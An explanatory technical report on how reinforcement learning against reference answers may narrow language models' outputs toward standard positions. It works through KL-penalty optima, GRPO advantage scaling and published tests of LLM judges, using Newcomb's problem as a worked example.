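# How reinforcement learning against reference answers pushes language models toward standard positions

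## What reference-anchored training is and what it is said to do

Reference-anchored reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training language models. The model answers a prompt, a scoring procedure compares the answer with a reference answer that an expert or a stronger model wrote beforehand, and training makes answers that agree with the reference more likely. Developers use these methods for medicine, science, writing and other fields where a program cannot simply check whether an answer is right. The worry is that a model rewarded for agreeing with standard answers may drift toward standard answers in general, and so become a poor source of new ideas in philosophy or in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

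### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one, so the same prompt can produce many different answers, some common and some rare. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For a given prompt, the policy is a probability distribution over all possible answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, treats the whole answer as a single action that earns one number, the reward.

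In a typical round of training, the trainer draws several answers to the same prompt from the policy. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used sixteen. A scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, usually the group's average, to get the advantage, A. It then moves the model's parameters in the direction A × ∇ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. Answers that score above the average become more probable and the rest become less probable, so even a decent answer becomes less probable if the other answers in its group scored higher. The algorithm uses only answers that the policy produced, so it cannot reward an idea that never appears in the samples.

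### Why developers turned to reference answers

In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to set because a program can run a fixed check, such as whether a final number matches the known result or whether code passes its tests. This is called a verifiable reward. Such checks take little compute and are hard to game, but they fail on prose. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can write rules to cover all the ways of phrasing a correct free-form answer. They show a case where both hand-written rules and a specially trained checking model reject two correct answers.

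One alternative is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Gunjal and colleagues object that such models reward surface features like length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. Another alternative is a judge, a language model that scores outputs. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, describes the scores of judges without explicit criteria as often unreliable and inconsistent. A reference answer gives the judge something to compare the output with.

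Reference answers are also easy to get, because many already exist and language models can write more. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) drew its training data from a pool of 50,000 prompts. People wrote 45.2% of the reference answers in that pool, and language models wrote most or all of the rest. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a single model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite every reference in its set. The "standard answer" in this kind of training is therefore often what some other language model tends to write, which matters for the worry about sameness.

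### Newcomb's problem as an example

Many philosophical questions have answers that no program can check. This report uses one of these questions, Newcomb's problem, as an example throughout. Robert Nozick introduced it to the philosophical literature in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor forecast that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the chooser would take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left. Should the chooser take only the opaque box or both?

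The textbook answer to Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and, whatever they are, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. The minority answer among decision theorists is to take only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always leave with a million dollars. A less familiar argument for taking one box is that the predictor might work by running a faithful simulation of the chooser. The chooser then can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. So even someone who follows the textbook approach and considers only what her choice causes has a reason to take one box. Versions of this argument have been published, but an ordinary reference answer would probably leave it out.

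### Four ways a reference answer enters the reward

The reward can come from the policy's own probability of producing the reference. In the version by Yu and colleagues, the policy writes out its reasoning and then an answer. The program replaces that answer with the reference and computes the probability that the policy assigns to each token of the reference. The reward is the average of these probabilities minus the same average computed without the reasoning. The policy's own answer does not affect it. Yu and colleagues use an average because a product is too sensitive to single tokens. With token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. If the reference answer to Newcomb's problem is "take both boxes", reasoning that favors taking one box gets a low reward, because the policy is unlikely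 to write "take both boxes" after it.

A judge can also compare the output with the reference directly. Gunjal and colleagues used this method as a baseline. Their judge received the prompt, the output and the reference, and scored the output from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to 0 to 1. If the reference is a two-box essay, a judge might give another two-box essay a 9 and an equally careful one-box essay a 6.

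A more elaborate method turns the reference into a rubric, a weighted checklist of criteria for one prompt. *The Rules of the Game* distinguishes the rubric, which is the standard, from the judge, which applies it. Gunjal and colleagues had a strong model read each reference answer and write 7 to 20 criteria from it, with labels from "Essential" (weight 1.0) through "Important" (0.7) to "Optional" (0.3), plus a list of pitfalls. In one version, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In another, the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall score. A verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

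How much weight a rubric gives the conclusion depends on who or what writes it. Lambert reprints a prompt for generating rubrics on science questions, which instructs the model to include an Essential criterion whenever the question requires a clear conclusion. It also instructs the model to use the reference only as guidance, because the reference is not necessarily exhaustive, so a good rubric writer could allow other answers. If the writer doesn't, a rubric for Newcomb's problem might put 1.0 on concluding "take both", 0.7 on each of two supporting points and 0.3 on brevity. A one-box answer that meets every other criterion would then earn 1.7 out of 2.7, or 0.63.

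The last method rewards overlap with the reference's words or style. Chang and colleagues used BLEU, an old measure from machine translation that counts the runs of one to four words that an output shares with a reference and penalises outputs that are too short. Jiang and colleagues had a language model pick out the reference's key points and a few key words for each, about 15% of the text in all. Each key point's score is the length of the longest series of key words that appears in the same order in both texts, divided by the length of the longer key-word list. The reward for content is the average of these scores. If the reference has "predictor, fixed, dominance, both boxes" and the output has "dominance, fixed, both boxes", the output contains three of the four key words but scores only 0.5, because at most two of them are in the right order. Small programs check style, such as length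 and formatting.

### The reference answer is not the reference policy

Much of this literature uses the word "reference" for two unrelated things. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Training often includes a charge for moving away from it, the KL penalty, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

expected reward − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

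where D_KL measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Jiang and colleagues have both in the same set-up: π_ref in the penalty, and a reference answer z inside the reward.

The reward moves the policy toward one reference answer, or a few, while the penalty keeps it close to the model's initial range of answers, which may have been wide. A large β, which strengthens the penalty, could therefore preserve variety even while the reward works against it. But many developers have dropped the penalty, and Lambert notes that it has become less common with the shift to verifiable rewards. The theory of convergence starts by working out mathematically what the objective implies for the final distribution of answers.

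### The claim of convergence

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, state part of the worry plainly. In their view, methods that reward the probability of a reference answer tend to overfit to that answer and so restrict the variety of outputs, most of all in tasks like writing, where many answers are acceptable. They say so to motivate a method of their own, which is a reason for some caution. The full claim goes further than theirs and has four links:

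1. The judge, or whatever formula stands in for it, marks down sound answers that depart from the reference.
2. Optimisation amplifies the markdown.
3. The policy's outputs become alike.
4. Original ideas become rare.

Each link needs its own evidence, since any of them can fail while the others hold.

Training against a reference answer marks down responses that depart from it. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, a plain-language overview, Wolfe points out that an open-ended question has many good answers, so a response that departs from the reference is not necessarily bad. Such responses are often worse, though. Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. With five references, BLEU agreed with people 74.2% of the time, close to the rate for the larger of two strong reward models, while always picking the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time.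 Likeness to good references is therefore a fair sign of quality on everyday requests. But this average is little guide to the rare answers that are both unusual and sound, and learning how those are scored requires giving them to a judge.

Amplification happens as updates accumulate. Suppose the policy draws four answers to Newcomb's problem. Two give the textbook answer and score 0.9, one gives the minority answer and scores 0.6, and one gives the simulation argument and scores 0.4. The average is 0.7, so the minority answer is 0.1 below average and becomes less probable, even though its score was decent. As later groups contain more textbook answers, the average rises toward 0.9, and a score of 0.6 ends up almost 0.3 below it. Whether a real run goes that far depends on its length, on β and on how consistently the judge scores, and only theory and actual training runs can settle that.

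To show that outputs have become alike, a researcher has to sample many answers to the same prompts before and after training. Even then, a loss of variety may be harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes also stops giving a variety of wrong answers. The loss may also come from an earlier stage of training that didn't use reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues, however, say that training on their key-word reward preserves the diversity of outputs.

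The step from varied samples to original ideas is the hardest to test. One policy could produce a hundred varied essays on Newcomb's problem that all repeat standard arguments, while another could produce nearly the same original essay every time. Varied samples are more likely to include a rare idea, but someone who knows the field still has to judge whether it is new and any good.

### Wording, argument and conclusion

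Two answers can be alike in wording, argument or conclusion, and they can easily share one of these without the others. Two essays on Newcomb's problem can both recommend taking both boxes, one because the contents are already fixed and the other because the predictor's record can't be trusted. The simulation argument and the minority answer also lead to the same choice for quite different reasons.

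Researchers usually measure variety in wording by word overlap. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, count the distinct runs of one to five words across a set of answers and divide by the number that random drawing would produce, so a higher score means more varied wording.

Researchers usually measure variety in meaning by embedding distance. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between all pairs of answers (120 pairs for sixteen answers) is called semantic diversity. Of the common measures, it comes closest to capturing variety of argument, but not very close. A one-box essay and a two-box essay discuss the same predictor, boxes and money, so their embeddings may be similar even when the essays sharply disagree.

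Measuring disagreement requires a different tool, a classifier that compares two answers and estimates whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Stance diversity is the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that the classifier labels as contradictory. This measure misses different arguments for the same conclusion, and it can count incoherence as a diversity of views. Karouzos and colleagues found that one model still contradicted itself across samples on contested topics after its answers had otherwise grown alike, and they could not tell whether this reflected a range of positions or incoherence.

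Whether training appears to raise or lower diversity can depend on the measure. When the same researchers compared story writing by a base model and the fully trained model built from it, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model varied its wording more but told more similar stories. Its training was not mainly reference-anchored, so the comparison doesn't show whether reference-anchored training has this effect.

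The form of the reward probably affects whether a model's answers come to resemble the reference in wording, argument or conclusion. A BLEU reward directly favors wording that matches the reference. A rubric with an Essential criterion for "take both boxes" rewards that conclusion in any wording, and if its other criteria list the textbook's supporting points, it rewards the textbook's argument too. Remedies also differ in which kind of resemblance they reduce. Huang and colleagues test for diversity by measuring how much probability a trained model gives to rewordings of the reference that remain consistent with it. On Newcomb's problem, a model could do very well on that test by phrasing the case for two boxes in many ways, without ever recommending one box.

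## What the theory predicts about convergence

The policy that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight β has an exact formula. It gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. We can use this formula to calculate how much a small preference for standard answers would grow during training, but not to determine whether judges have such a preference.

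### The optimum under a KL penalty

Write R(y) for the reward of answer y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) for its probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. Written out in full, the objective is

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where both sums run over all possible answers to one prompt. Now define a target distribution

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log G(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. Putting this in place of R(y) cancels the terms in π_ref, and the objective becomes

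β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ G).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the single best policy is G.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(R/β) is the evidence that the reward supplies. On this reading, β determines how much a given difference in score counts as evidence. Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z and shows this directly:

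G(a)/G(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp[(R(a) − R(b))/β].

If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was, whatever the value of β. If the rewards differ, the ratio is multiplied by the exponential of the gap divided by β, so halving β squares the factor. A gap of 0.1, about one point on a ten-point scale, multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by 2.7 when β is 0.1 and by 148 when β is 0.02.

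### Newcomb's problem with numbers

Suppose that a reference policy answers Newcomb's problem with the textbook argument for taking both boxes 60% of the time, the minority argument for taking one box 30% of the time, and the simulation argument 10% of the time. Suppose also that a judge with a two-box reference answer scores these arguments 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If β = 0.1, each 0.1 below the top score multiplies an answer's weight by 0.368, so the weights are 0.600, 0.110 and 0.014. Dividing by their total, 0.724, gives new shares of about 83%, 15% and 2%.

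| Setting | Canonical | Minority | Novel | Chance that two answers use different arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 54% |
| Equal rewards, any β | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 54% |
| β = 1 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 52% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 29% |
| β = 0.02 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 0.7% |

The judge in this example rates all three essays highly, but at β = 0.02 the policy writes the textbook one almost every time.

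The formula predicts that probability will concentrate on whichever answer the judge scores higher, whether or not it is the textbook one. If the scores were reversed, with 0.9 for the simulation argument and 0.7 for the textbook argument, the simulation argument would end up with 98% of the probability at β = 0.02. The model converges on the canonical position only if the judge scores that position higher or the reference policy already gave it most of the probability.

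Under the formula, answers can converge on a conclusion while their arguments and wording stay varied. An "answer" in the derivation is a complete text, and each share in the table combines a huge number of texts. If the judge gives every version of the textbook argument the same score, their relative probabilities do not change, and the policy keeps all its ways of phrasing that argument. Likewise, a reward that depends only on the conclusion would not change the mix of arguments for the favored conclusion.

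If the judge would score the same essay differently on different days, R(y) is the average of those scores, so random errors cancel and don't affect the optimum. A consistent markdown of 0.1 on an essay can affect the optimum because it lowers the average.

### Why changing the penalty's direction does not remove the problem

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over answers from the policy being trained. The forward KL, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over answers from the reference policy. It becomes very large if the policy being trained almost never gives an answer that the reference policy often gives, so many researchers expect it to protect variety.

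That expectation comes from a different problem, in which a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one and cannot fit it all. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that it does not carry over to reward maximisation. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the old ratios alone. When the rewards differ and β shrinks, Λ moves down toward the highest reward, and the answer with that reward takes nearly all the probability.

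In the Newcomb example, a forward penalty gives shares of 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04 at β = 0.1, and 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 at β = 0.02. The policy does concentrate as β falls, but far less sharply than under the reverse penalty, where the novel answer's share at β = 0.02 was about a thousand times smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that neither direction guarantees variety. The direction can still matter a good deal at a particular β, although the same β does not give the same protection in both cases.

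Their main point is about the settings developers choose. They describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, with a reverse penalty, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring of two answers that were equally likely before training more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. Perfect optimisation would therefore produce a policy with effectively one answer. In their small simulations, a low β made the policy collapse onto the highest-scoring option, while a high β kept more of the good options but also put more probability on bad ones.

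They also count equal rewards among the causes of collapse, because they call a target diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. A policy that starts at 60:30:10 and stays there may fail that standard, even though reinforcement learning preserved the imbalance rather than creating it. They therefore propose rescaling the rewards so that good but rare answers can catch up.

The ratio formula also gives the value of β at which a rare answer overtakes a common one. In one simulation, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and was nearly seven times as likely under the reference policy as a rarer answer with a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

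The same calculation shows that a strong penalty (a large β) protects the minority positions that a model already holds, but also keeps very rare ideas rare, however good they are. Suppose that the reference policy produces an excellent new argument about Newcomb's problem once in a million answers, and the textbook argument in 60% of them. To become as common as the textbook argument, the new one must outscore it by 13.3 × β. At β = 0.02 that is 0.27, a gap that a discerning judge might give. At β = 0.1 it is 1.33, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

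### Why a nonzero probability is not diversity

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its proof, under a heading which states that KL and entropy regularisation prevent mode collapse, starts from the same formula. The reference policy gives every answer a probability above zero, and an exponential is always above zero, so their product is too. The paper concludes that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution", where the support is the set of answers with nonzero probability.

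The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that every answer stays in the support. This is a very weak property, because a policy can have it and still have collapsed in any sense that matters to a reader. In the Newcomb example at β = 0.02, the simulation argument has a probability of about 0.0000075, so someone who drew a hundred answers would have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

Ordinary language models have this property anyway, because they compute token probabilities with the softmax function, whose outputs are always above zero apart from numerical rounding. A model that in practice writes the same essay every time would therefore also pass the test.

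Korbak and colleagues use the formula to make the more moderate claim that the KL penalty explains how trained models keep the original model's fluency and diversity. Their analysis and that of GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same optimum but emphasize different ranges of β. At β = 1 the Newcomb shares barely change, which fits the claim that the penalty preserves diversity. At the small values that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, that claim fails unless the judge scores the competing answers almost identically.

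### What happens without a penalty

With β = 0, the objective is just the expected reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this. They argue that nobody would want a language model that produces only the top answer, even if it really is the best one. They concede that one might care only about the best output for a task like translation, but reply that a full range of outputs also shows how uncertain the model is.

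Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim. They argue that maximising expected reward leads to collapse even among equally good answers, because of how the learning proceeds. Their model is an idealised learner with one adjustable number for each possible outcome, which climbs smoothly toward higher expected reward. If p_i is the current probability of outcome i and a_i is its advantage, then

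rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

The probabilities appear on the right because the learner updates an outcome only when it samples that outcome, and it samples common outcomes more often. In the Newcomb example the average reward is 0.85, so the advantages are 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. Multiplying each advantage by its answer's share gives 0.030, −0.015 and −0.015, so the textbook answer gains on both others. As its share grows, its updates get more weight, which is the feedback loop Sinha and colleagues describe.

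The paper's claim about equal rewards is only partly right. If every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero, and under the paper's equation the probabilities don't change. But the loop does operate when equally good answers compete alongside worse ones. Suppose a standard answer has 50% of the probability, an equally good novel answer has 10%, and poor answers have 40%. The good answers score 1 and the poor ones 0. Both good answers have an advantage of 0.4, but probability times advantage is 0.20 for the standard answer and 0.04 for the novel one. Under the equation, by the time the poor answers have fallen to 10%, the standard answer has risen to about 82% and the novel one has fallen to about 8%, despite its perfect score. The standard answer's lead keeps growing after that, but more and more slowly, because the drift shrinks along with the share of poor answers.

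With a reverse KL penalty, the optimum would have kept the two good answers at their original ratio of five to one. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty changes the objective, so the theorem does not prove that penalised training collapses.

They illustrate the loop on a small grid with two end points that earn the same reward. Thirty-five paths lead to the first and seven to the second. Training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, reached both end points early on but finished at the first nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for random behavior. A canonical position that a model can reach through many familiar lines of reasoning might have a similar advantage over one it can reach through few. The grid does not show how large that effect is in a language model, where updating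 one answer also changes the probabilities of related answers.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

Verifiable rewards, and rubrics with a single yes-or-no criterion, give only 0 or 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes this case. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes gets the same expected reward, so a policy that always writes the same passing essay does as well as one that writes a hundred different passing essays.

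Passing answers all earn the same reward under pass-or-fail scoring, and a small KL penalty then favors keeping a variety of them. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference policy with all failing answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. If the Newcomb judge passes any essay that scores at least 0.75, the textbook and minority answers end up at 0.67 and 0.33, and the simulation argument disappears. If it passes all three, the shares stay at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Pass-or-fail scoring can therefore preserve minority positions better than graded scoring, because the minority essay's lower score doesn't reduce its share once it has passed.

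However, a real model may not be able to represent the filtered model. A language model can easily learn to repeat one passing answer, since it only has to make the right token likely at each step. It is much harder to spread probability over all passing answers in the right proportions while avoiding failing ones. When β is small, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs almost any loss of variety, so training pushes toward the concentrated policies the model can reach.

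Dymetman demonstrates this with a tiny model that writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which nine of the 27 possible sequences do. The model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six passing sequences with a different middle token, which the trained model rarely produced.

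A full-sized language model is far more flexible than this one, and Dymetman calls the general conclusion a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. Greater flexibility may not prevent collapse, though. When he removed the restriction so that the model could represent the filtered model exactly, gradient ascent from the original model still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β largely avoided the collapse, so the result depended on where training started as well as on the objective.

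His formulas also show that the amount of protection depends on the reference policy's pass rate as well as on β. For the optimal policy to pass 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time.

### How GRPO magnifies small gaps

The derivations so far use the rewards as the judge gives them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Dymetman describes as the dominant algorithm for training with verifiable rewards, rescales them first. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get the answer's advantage, then divides that advantage by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

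Suppose seven of eight answers to Newcomb's problem get the same score and the eighth scores lower by an amount g. The seven are then g/8 above the average and the eighth is 7g/8 below it. The standard deviation is 0.33g, so dividing these differences by it cancels g and gives the eighth answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. (With the sample standard deviation, the values are −2.47 and +0.35.) A deduction of 0.01 therefore has the same effect on the update as a deduction of 0.5.

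Some variants leave out the division. Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, only subtracts the average. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Under Dr. GRPO, a markdown of 0.01 gives the odd answer an advantage of about −0.009, and a markdown of 0.4 gives it −0.35, so a trivial difference in score produces only a small negative advantage.

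Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify a preference for the odd answer. If the judge likes that answer best, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, which strongly pushes the model toward a rare success. These extreme figures occur only when the other seven scores agree. If a judge's scores for equally good essays vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, consistently marking the odd essay down by 0.01 lowers its average advantage by only about 0.1. GRPO can therefore magnify a small bias more when the judge is coarse or very consistent than when it is erratic.

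The exponential formula describes GRPO only roughly because the scale changes from group to group. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's KL penalty may estimate the forward KL, although its designers intended the reverse. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* identifies a bias in GRPO's gradient and corrects the KL term by reweighting each token according to how much the policy has changed since generating it.

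### What the formulas leave open

Several experiments with reference-built rewards set the KL coefficient β to zero, and the optimum predicts their results poorly. In theory, a policy trained without a penalty ends up giving only the top-scoring answers, but real training stops long before that. *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, adds that learning from the policy's own samples favors solutions close to the starting model even when the objective has no KL term.

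In a simplified model, training for longer has the same effect as lowering β. Suppose each update multiplies an answer's probability by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After n updates with no penalty, the result is identical to the optimum for a penalty of β = 1/(nη). With η = 0.1, a hundred updates produce the β = 0.1 row of the table above, and five hundred produce the β = 0.02 row. Real updates do not follow this rule exactly, so the correspondence is only rough.

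The larger gap is that the theory takes the rewards as given. In the Newcomb example, the optimal shares differ from the starting shares only because the scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 differ. The mathematics of the objective can't establish whether a judge with a two-box reference answer would mark down a sound one-box essay, or do so consistently enough for the difference to accumulate, because that depends on the judge.

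## Tests of judges: how they score sound answers that depart from the reference

Researchers measure how a reference answer affects a judge by holding a set of answers fixed and changing only what the judge sees. A judge over-credits when it accepts a wrong answer and under-credits when it marks a sound answer as wrong or weak. The worry about convergence depends on judges under-crediting sound answers that differ from the reference. A single accuracy figure can hide this problem, because a reference may prevent many over-crediting errors while causing a few under-crediting ones.

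### Grading physics with and without the solution

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) used 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks, most of them worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, wrote the answers. Three people marked each answer, and their majority verdict served as the standard. Five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, then marked the same answers both without and with the official solution.

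Giving the judges the solution reduced the average error of their combined mark from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks. Yeadon and colleagues then looked at the answers on which all five judges completely contradicted the human markers. Without the solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero. With it, they did so for only two, which is the 85% reduction the study reports. But the number of answers that people had given full marks and all five judges gave zero rose from 9 to 12.

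Some of these rejected answers differed from the solution only in rounding. One question asked how much longer a 100-meter soccer field is than a 100-yard football field. The official solution was 9.4 yards, and the judges rejected 9.361. Other rejected answers were rough estimates, such as of how many books a library could hold, or explanations that were physically sound but worded unexpectedly.

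Yeadon and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the kind of error the judge makes. Seeing the solution gives a judge the right number to compare with, so it can correct itself if it has accepted a wrong answer that looks plausible. This doesn't help if the judge has rejected a correct answer over its rounding or wording, since the physics was never the problem. They suggest, only as a possibility, that the solution may even lead to more of these rejections by acting as a stricter template, against which more valid phrasings look wrong.

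A rise from 9 to 12 could easily be chance. The 652 answers that people gave full marks are better evidence, because a judge can only err on them by marking too low. On average, the judges' combined mark for these answers fell 7.9% short of full marks without the solution and 8.4% short with it, so the solution made almost no difference. The overall improvement must have come from the other 499 answers, where these averages imply that the error fell from about 19% to about 8%. Overall, a correct reference made the judges tougher on flawed answers without making them noticeably tougher on sound ones.

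That is reassuring, but most of the 652 sound answers probably reached the same result as the official solution, so the average is weak evidence about the few that took an unusual route. The prompt that included the official solution also told judges to be strict about what earns credit, while the prompt without it did not, so some of the extra strictness may come from that instruction.

### Why a true sentence can look unsupported

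A news article has many acceptable summaries, unlike a physics question, which usually has one right result. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the company Hosho, tested how a reference summary affects a judge's search for factual errors. They recorded their predictions before the runs, but only privately. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 632 sentences from news summaries. Human annotators had found errors in 320 of them and none in the other 312. The judge saw the summary alone, or with the original article, a human-written reference summary, or both.

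| What the judge saw with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% |
| Article | 84% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% |

Given only the article, the judge accepted most of the correct sentences. When it was also given the reference, it caught more of the errors (93.1% instead of 84.4%), but it wrongly flagged correct sentences more than twice as often. The problem came from omissions in the reference, which contained no errors.

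Suppose an article reports that a council approved a bridge, what the bridge will cost and why residents objected, but the reference summary covers only the approval and the cost. A sentence about the objections is true to the article, but a judge that compares it with the reference finds no support for it. The judge could still check the article, but Kumar and colleagues suggest that it relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one for the relevant passage. They did not test this explanation separately.

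The result held up in repeat runs with fresh judgments, but it comes from one judge and one dataset. The rate of false accusations also depends partly on the method, which counted an accusation if the judge made it in any of three attempts. That rule applied in every condition, so it doesn't explain why adding the reference raised the rate so much.

If the reference contains only the textbook argument about Newcomb's problem, an essay that uses the simulation argument could be marked down in the same way, even though that argument is sound. However, the news judge's task was to find unsupported claims, while a judge of essays might treat an extra argument as a strength.

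In the same paper, a reference helped on short factual questions, where the judge had to tell correct answers from invented ones in 500 pairs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and invented answers, was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead of the passage. With the reference, it wrongly marked only 4.4% of correct answers as invented. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and harms when it is one of many acceptable outputs.

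They qualify the first half of that conclusion themselves, noting that a correct answer in this test repeats the reference and is therefore easy to accept. Because the test contained almost no sound answers that departed from the reference, it could hardly show whether judges give such answers too little credit.

### When the reference is wrong

If the reference is false, every correct answer departs from it. Yeadon and colleagues created false references by having a model corrupt each physics solution, for example by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or making it ten times too large. The five judges then marked the same answers again.

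On the 652 fully correct answers, individual judges withheld between about 4% and 12% of the marks in the earlier conditions, and between 29% and 60% when given a false solution. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks. The judges' combined marks still ranked the answers much as people did. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.885 with the true solution to 0.772 with the false one.

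More reasoning did not reliably keep judges from marking down correct answers. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to reason step by step before giving a mark, its average error under false solutions fell from 36.9% to 25.3%. But a related model trained to reason at length before answering had an error of 39.1%, slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3.2's original 36.9%.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, seem to report the opposite, that judges often ignore the reference. They took about 3,450 short factual questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with a false one. One version used a random answer of the same type, so the reference for the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup could be someone who never played football. In the other, GPT-5 wrote a more plausible wrong answer. Thirteen judges then graded two answers to each question, one true and one that matched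 the false reference. The prompt defined a correct answer as one that agreed with the reference.

On science questions with random replacements, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. That looks like a judge that disregards the reference, but separating the two kinds of answers gives a different picture. These are the results for three judges on the same science questions:

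| Judge | Rejected the true answer | Accepted the answer that matched the false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% |

The physics study had no answers written to match the false solutions, so its results for fully correct answers can be compared only with the first column. Like the physics judges, which often rejected correct answers, GPT-4o rejected the true answer in that column between 85.5% and 99.5% of the time across all four datasets and both kinds of replacement. Its low accuracy came from the other column, where it also rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-4o behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and what the model already knew.

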